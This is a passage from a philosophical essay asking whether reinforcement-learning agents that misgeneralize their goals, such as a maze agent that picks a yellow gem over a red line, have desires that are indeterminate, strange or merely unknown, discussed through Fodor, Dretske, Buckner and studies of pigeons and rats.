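But the critic could be the same one that gave black a constant bonus in Ninja. Did the agent already want black there, or did it acquire the desire when it reached a game with a button? On Schroeder and Arpaly's theory, a desire persists when nothing activates it. If we apply this to the critic, as the feature view does, the agent wanted black all along, because it was always organised to produce the 1.98. The trigger-based theory would then have no advantage over the value-based one.

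To keep the advantage, the theorist has to count only the signals that features produced in the conditions the agent learned in. This isn't arbitrary, because the agent learned only from those signals. A network also responds to countless images it will never receive, and few people would count each of those responses as a desire. The drawback is that two agents with identical networks may want different things because only one trained in a game where the floor could change colour.

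## Are the desires indeterminate, strange or merely unknown?

A critic can assign high value to black floors, end walls or doors that happen to stand beside lamps, and it sounds absurd to say that an agent wants such things. But people who find it absurd may object for different reasons. They may think the desire is *indeterminate*, because no fact about the agent, its history or its surroundings makes one content the right one. They may think it is *strange*, with a definite content that no person would want or that English has no word for. Or they may think it is merely *unknown*, with a definite and ordinary content, such as touching lamps, that nobody has yet identified.

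To tell whether a desire is indeterminate, strange or merely unknown, we can pick an object the agent never met in training and ask whether getting it would satisfy the desire. If the desire is indeterminate, the question has no answer. If it is strange, there is an answer, which may surprise us. If it is unknown, the answer wouldn't surprise us, but we lack the evidence to give it. Watching the agent in more situations can supply that evidence. We can recognize a strange desire when an odd description predicts the agent's choices and no ordinary one does. Indeterminacy is harder to observe, because several descriptions of the desire would fit equally well however much we learned, so the case for it usually rests on an argument about which facts could determine what the agent desires.

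### A yellow gem or a red line

The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues leaves all three complaints open. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Unlike the coin in CoinRun, the yellow line was placed at random in each maze, so the agent could not find it by learning to go to a fixed location.

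The agent may have wanted yellow things all along, or it may have wanted yellow lines and mistaken the gem for one. Or perhaps nothing about the agent distinguished wanting yellow things from wanting yellow lines, so that neither description is better than the other. It is also possible that the agent wanted a yellow line and took the gem as a substitute, since the test mazes contained no yellow line. Similarly, a shopper who wants green grapes but finds only red grapes and green plums may buy the plums without mistaking them for grapes, and we wouldn't conclude that any green fruit would have suited her equally well.

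Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed up the result by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They conclude that the agents learned to detect the goal through one colour channel. A screen image has three channels, which are grids of numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue light at each point. Yellow is strong in both red and green, while pure red has no green. If an agent relied on the green channel, it would detect the yellow gem easily and the red line hardly at all, so it would go to the gem. It would go to a white object just as readily, because white is also strong in green.

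The choices that would separate the candidates are easy to list:

| Objects on offer | Agent that follows yellow | Agent that follows the green channel | Agent that follows only yellow lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, red line | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Yellow gem, yellow line | No preference | No preference | Line |
| Yellow gem, white gem | Yellow gem | No preference | No preference |

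The 89% comes from the kind of choice in the top row. It is evidence against an agent that follows only yellow lines and has no fallback, but it doesn't show whether the agent is responding to yellow or to the green channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the choice of channel is arbitrary. When they retrained agents by the same procedure with a different random seed, which changes the chance elements of training, the preference between colour and shape could change, and a few seeds produced agents that behaved quite unlike the rest. The procedure leaves open which agent will result, but each agent's desires may be definite once it exists, as two children with the same upbringing may each have a firm favourite colour. The variation between seeds suggests that the desires are indeterminate only to someone who already thinks that content comes from training history. On that view, agents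 with relevantly similar histories should want the same thing whatever their seeds, and they differ only in the errors they make.

### The disjunction problem

The gem raises the disjunction problem, which came up earlier when Joan took a fox for a cat. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) made the problem famous as an objection to causal theories of content. Suppose the maze agent has a feature that both yellow lines and yellow gems activate. The feature correlates more closely with "yellow line or yellow gem" than with "yellow line", so if correlation fixes content, the feature means "yellow line or yellow gem" and the agent in front of the gem has made no mistake.

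Dretske's 1981 solution separates a learning period from what comes after. While the pupil is learning, a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger the state, and this fixes its content. If other kinds of things trigger the state later, those are errors.

Fodor objects that learning has no definite end, and that the proposal leaves no room for innate information to be false. Neither objection matters much for the maze agent, whose engineers stopped its training at a definite step and gave it no innate beliefs. His main objection does apply. If a gem had appeared in the last few minutes of training, the network would have gone for it, because by then it was almost the same as the one the researchers tested. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, training established a link with "yellow line or yellow gem" from the start. Fodor notes that Dretske himself counts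 such cases. Dretske holds that if someone on a planet with two indistinguishable liquids learns the word "water" from samples of only one, her belief that something is water is the belief that it is one liquid or the other.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil for responding to the wrong thing. Fodor rejects this because content would then depend on what the teacher intends, and the aim was to explain how anything comes to have content without assuming that some things already do. The reply looks more plausible for the maze agent, because its teacher is a program that can withhold a reward without intending anything. However, a program for mazes without gems needs no rule about gems. Anyone who added gems to the training would have had to decide whether to reward the agent for collecting them, presumably based on what the agent was for. Langosco and colleagues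 concede that the agent's purpose matters, since they call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems.

Fodor also gives an example of a thing with no definite content. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, and nothing makes one of these the temperature the coin represents and the other a background condition. A thermometer is different because it is for measuring the air temperature. The maze agent is like the thermometer in that training shaped it to find what is rewarded. But it is like the coin in that nothing in its training determines whether it is for finding yellow things or yellow lines, since the two always appeared together.

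### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, published in 1987, doesn't involve training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with dogs and foxes. Both can cause a person's "dog" state, but foxes do so only because they look like dogs, and dogs would cause it whether or not foxes did. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs and not the other way round. According to Fodor, a state means whatever has the connection on which all the others depend.

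The dependence has to hold at the present moment, and the entry uses Pavlov's dog to explain why. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean "food". Suppose the critic of the agent in the corridor gives the door a weight of 1 and the lamp a weight of 0. The door acquired its value because of the lamp, but the door's effect no longer depends on the lamp, so Fodor's theory gives no grounds for saying that the door feature represents lamps.

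For the maze agent, we have to ask whether gems would still activate the feature if lines stopped doing so, and vice versa. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, considers a person who confuses shrews with mice, and objects that we can break each animal's connection to the "mouse" state either by changing how the animal looks or by changing how the person responds to that look. If either animal stopped looking like a mouse, the other would still cause the state, but if the person stopped responding to the mousy look, neither would. We get a one-way dependence only if we break the shrews' connection by changing their look and the mice's connection by changing the person's response. The same is true of gems and lines if the agent's feature responds to colour alone. If we painted either one blue, the other would still activate the feature, but if we removed the response to yellow, neither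 would.

Fodor's account would work better for a feature that responds to shape as well as color. Suppose the feature has a strength of 1 for a yellow line and 0.6 for a yellow gem, and the rest of the network reacts to anything above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would cut off the gems and keep the lines, and no threshold would do the reverse. The connection with gems would then depend on the connection with lines, and we could fairly say that the agent wanted yellow lines and pursued gems by mistake.

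If the feature responds equally to yellow lines and yellow gems, it may have no content on Fodor's theory. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar problem about jade, which consists of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. Breaking the connection with either mineral would break the connection with the other, so neither is basic, and the same reasoning excludes jade itself. The yellow case differs because an engineer could add a filter that cancelled the response to yellow lines, and yellow objects of other shapes would still trigger the feature. The connection with yellow lines therefore depends on the connection with yellow, and not the reverse. Fodor's theory would then imply that this agent represents yellow things, and that its response to the gem was not a mistake.

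### Does new behaviour reveal content or only error?

People who agree about everything the agent does may still disagree about whether it wants the gem. Those who think its behaviour reveals what it wants argue that it already had the disposition to approach gems during training, although it never encountered one, and that this disposition explains its choices better than a desire for yellow lines would. Their opponents reply that everyone makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, and that such mistakes would be impossible if every response to something new counted as part of what someone wants.

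The opponents need a reason to disregard some responses, and they can't simply call the training mazes the normal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Fodor raised two difficulties for any appeal to normal conditions. The state might mean "yellow line in a maze of the training kind" rather than "yellow line". And even if it means "yellow line" in the training mazes, it might mean something broader in mazes that contain gems, so we would need a reason to think its meaning is the same in both.

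A person's other knowledge can supply such a reason. In another example from *Covariance II*, a girl called Broomhilda belongs to a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she practises on shrews, and she wouldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one. Her inner state still means "mouse" because she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. If someone told her she had caught a shrew, she would keep looking. The maze agent has no such knowledge, and nobody has shown that it would treat the gem as a failure.

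In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner proposes that content depends on this capacity for self-correction, the agent's ability to detect from errors in its own predictions that it has represented something wrongly, and so to do better in future. He argues that theories which look back to an agent's evolution or learning have trouble ascribing definite contents while leaving room for misrepresentation.

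Suppose the maze agent is still learning, its critic values the gem at 9, and reaching the gem ends the episode with no reward. The error is 0 − 9 = −9, a strong correction towards lines. On this approach, the agent wanted yellow lines and going for the gem was a mistake. But if the program had given a reward of 10 for gems, the error would have been +1 and the agent would have learned to value gems slightly more. As with the lamp and the door, what counts as a correction depends on the program. A frozen agent can't correct itself, so it is unclear whether Buckner's proposal would give its desires any content.

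### Contents that no word matches

A desire can be *coarse*, in the sense that it groups together things people keep apart, without being indeterminate. A person who wants a cup of tea and doesn't mind which cup has a definite desire that many cups would satisfy. In the same way, a desire for yellow things of any shape has a definite content, and a yellow gem would fully satisfy it.

The green channel is a less familiar example. White, yellow, turquoise and green objects all have high values in this channel, while red and blue ones do not. English has no word for this group, but we could state exactly which objects belong to it and use that to predict the agent's choices. If we said the agent wanted yellow things, we would wrongly predict that it doesn't want white gems. Its desire is determinate even though "yellow", "white" and "green" all describe it badly.

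Some features that networks use can't be described in terms of anything people see. Engineers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that nobody notices, and a network will classify it as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a new network only on altered pictures like this, called *adversarial examples*, with the apparently wrong labels. The network went on to classify ordinary pictures fairly well, so the faint patterns that people can't see must also be associated with cats in ordinary photographs.

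In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Buckner argues that such features may be useful for prediction though inscrutable to humans, and that we don't yet know whether they reflect something real in the world or are *artefacts*, by-products of how networks process images. If an agent's critic responded to a faint pattern that occurred with the goal, a tracking theorist could treat the pattern as a sign of the goal, but a defender of the feature view would have to say that the agent wanted the pattern. That desire would be strange, and probably also unknown, since nobody could see the pattern, but neither fact would make it indeterminate.

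### Pigeons that turn and rats that gnaw a lever

Animals also pursue odd things. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner gave eight hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six developed distinct habits. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived and so became more likely to do it again. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment with closer observation and doubted this explanation, because the birds mostly did the same thing, pecking, shortly before the food arrived.

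If Skinner was right, the pigeon had a strange habit, but we needn't ascribe a strange desire to it. It was hungry and ate the food, so we can say that it wanted food and that accidents of timing gave it a useless way of pursuing food. We can say this only because we have evidence of its desire for food that doesn't come from its turning. We have no such independent evidence of what the CoinRun agent wants when it runs past the coin.

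Rats provide a closer parallel to the agent at the green door. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A Selective Role for Dopamine in Stimulus-Reward Learning*, showed rats a lever for a few seconds and then delivered a food pellet elsewhere, whether or not the rat touched the lever. Some rats, called *goal-trackers*, learned to go to where the food would arrive. Others, called *sign-trackers*, went to the lever and often sniffed or gnawed it. Over training, the sign-trackers' dopamine response moved from the food to the lever, as it moved from the juice to the light in the monkeys that Pober discusses. It did not move in the goal-trackers, although they too had learned that the lever predicted food. A drug that blocks dopamine prevented rats from learning to approach the lever but not from learning to approach the food.

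The sign-trackers' attraction to the lever is definite, and other experiments suggest that it is more than a habit, since sign-trackers will learn a new action just to make the lever appear. Anyone who holds that an animal wants whatever reinforces its actions should accept that sign-trackers want the lever. Pober can say that they want food and that the lever is a cue for it, which fits their eating the pellets. But if the dopamine signal's move to the cue marks expected reward, the goal-trackers are awkward for his theory, because they act as though they expect food and the signal doesn't move. The lever shows, at least, that a sign can strongly attract an animal that also wants what the sign stands for.

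### When strangeness counts against a theory

When a theory attributes a strange desire to an agent, the strangeness may be an objection to the theory or a fact about the agent. One way to tell is to check whether the desire predicts what the agent does. If an agent chooses white gems as readily as yellow ones and ignores red lines, a desire for things strong in green light explains its behavior, and the strangeness is a fact about the agent. By contrast, a desire for black backgrounds would predict nothing about what the agent does in a Ninja level.

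We can also apply the theory to people, whose desires we know something about independently. The visual features that help someone recognise tea presumably include its brown colour. If the feature view implied that Nora wanted brown liquid, we could refute it by offering her muddy water. We can't refute the claim that a sign-tracking rat wants its lever in this way, because the rat does approach the lever. The case of Pober's Marge, who liked frog legs because they tasted of chicken, lies in between. The original reward theory ascribes a desire to her that is unexpected and that she would have denied, but that desire does predict what she orders later.

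Similar reasoning applies when the ascribed content is loose. If an agent treats lines and gems alike wherever it meets them, it is correct to ascribe a desire that covers both. But if the agent reliably chooses yellow lines over yellow gems, ascribing a desire for yellow things misses a distinction that the agent makes. Most experiments end before anyone has checked which is the case.

### Tests that could separate the candidates

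The simplest test is to change one feature at a time. The researchers would offer the maze agent a choice between a yellow line and a yellow gem, a yellow line and a red line, and a white gem and a yellow gem, with both objects equally far away. They would also place each object in a maze by itself, since a choice between two objects can't show whether the agent would have pursued either one alone.

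Tests of this sort would remove most of our ignorance. If the agent preferred yellow lines whenever it had the chance, the ordinary description would be right and the gem would have been a substitute. If it followed the green channel everywhere, we could no longer object that its desire is unknown, only that it is strange. The critic's outputs for the same images provide further evidence for anyone who distrusts behaviour as a guide, though they may not agree with the behaviour.

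Editing the network can reveal what produces these answers. Fodor could only imagine breaking the dependence between the responses to a yellow line and a yellow gem, but an engineer can measure it. She might silence a colour feature and measure how far the critic's value falls in front of each object, then switch the feature on in an empty maze and see whether the value rises. If silencing it removes both responses, the agent has one coarse feature, and our odd description is more than a summary of its choices. If the critic still gives the line half its original value, something else, perhaps shape, also contributes.

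When Hilton and colleagues edited out the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun, the agent still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so a single edit may miss some of the relevant features. Editing a separate critic also doesn't change the frozen agent's behaviour. And while we can learn from an edit which feature produces an effect, we can't learn from it whether that feature represents a colour or the goal that the colour indicated.

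The third test is to resume training after breaking the correlation, for instance by rewarding yellow lines but not yellow gems. Suppose two critics both value a yellow line at 1, but one puts all the weight on colour and the other puts half on colour and half on shape. If unrewarded gems and rewarded lines alternate, and each update moves the weights by a tenth of the error, then after ten of each the first critic still values a gem at about 0.52 and the second at about 0.26. The speed of unlearning is therefore informative about what the critic relied on, although testing both critics on a single gem before retraining would have separated them at once, since the first would value it at 1 and the second at 0.5.

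On a strict tracking theory, retraining can remove indeterminacy only in the retrained agent, which may have acquired a new desire instead of revealing its old one. Retraining that rewarded gems would have taught it the opposite.

Breaking a correlation can also take a great deal of variation. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

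Even after all these tests, a tracking theorist and someone who reads content from present dispositions could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the gem was a mistake. Further experiments on the agent would only add more responses to classify as desires or errors. If no fact favours either way of classifying them, the agent's desires really are indeterminate.

Egan raises a more general worry in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about attempts to explain mental content in terms of natural relations. She notes that the relations used in such theories connect a mental state with cows but equally with undetached parts of cows. Likewise, whenever the maze agent reaches a yellow line, it reaches undetached parts of one, and no maze could contain one without the other, so no test could separate these contents. But the same is true of Nora and her tea,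 so this is no special reason to deny that an artificial agent has definite desires. It may also be harmless for desire, since the same events would satisfy a desire under either description. A test could, however, separate the lamp from the green door, because someone can put them at opposite ends of the corridor.
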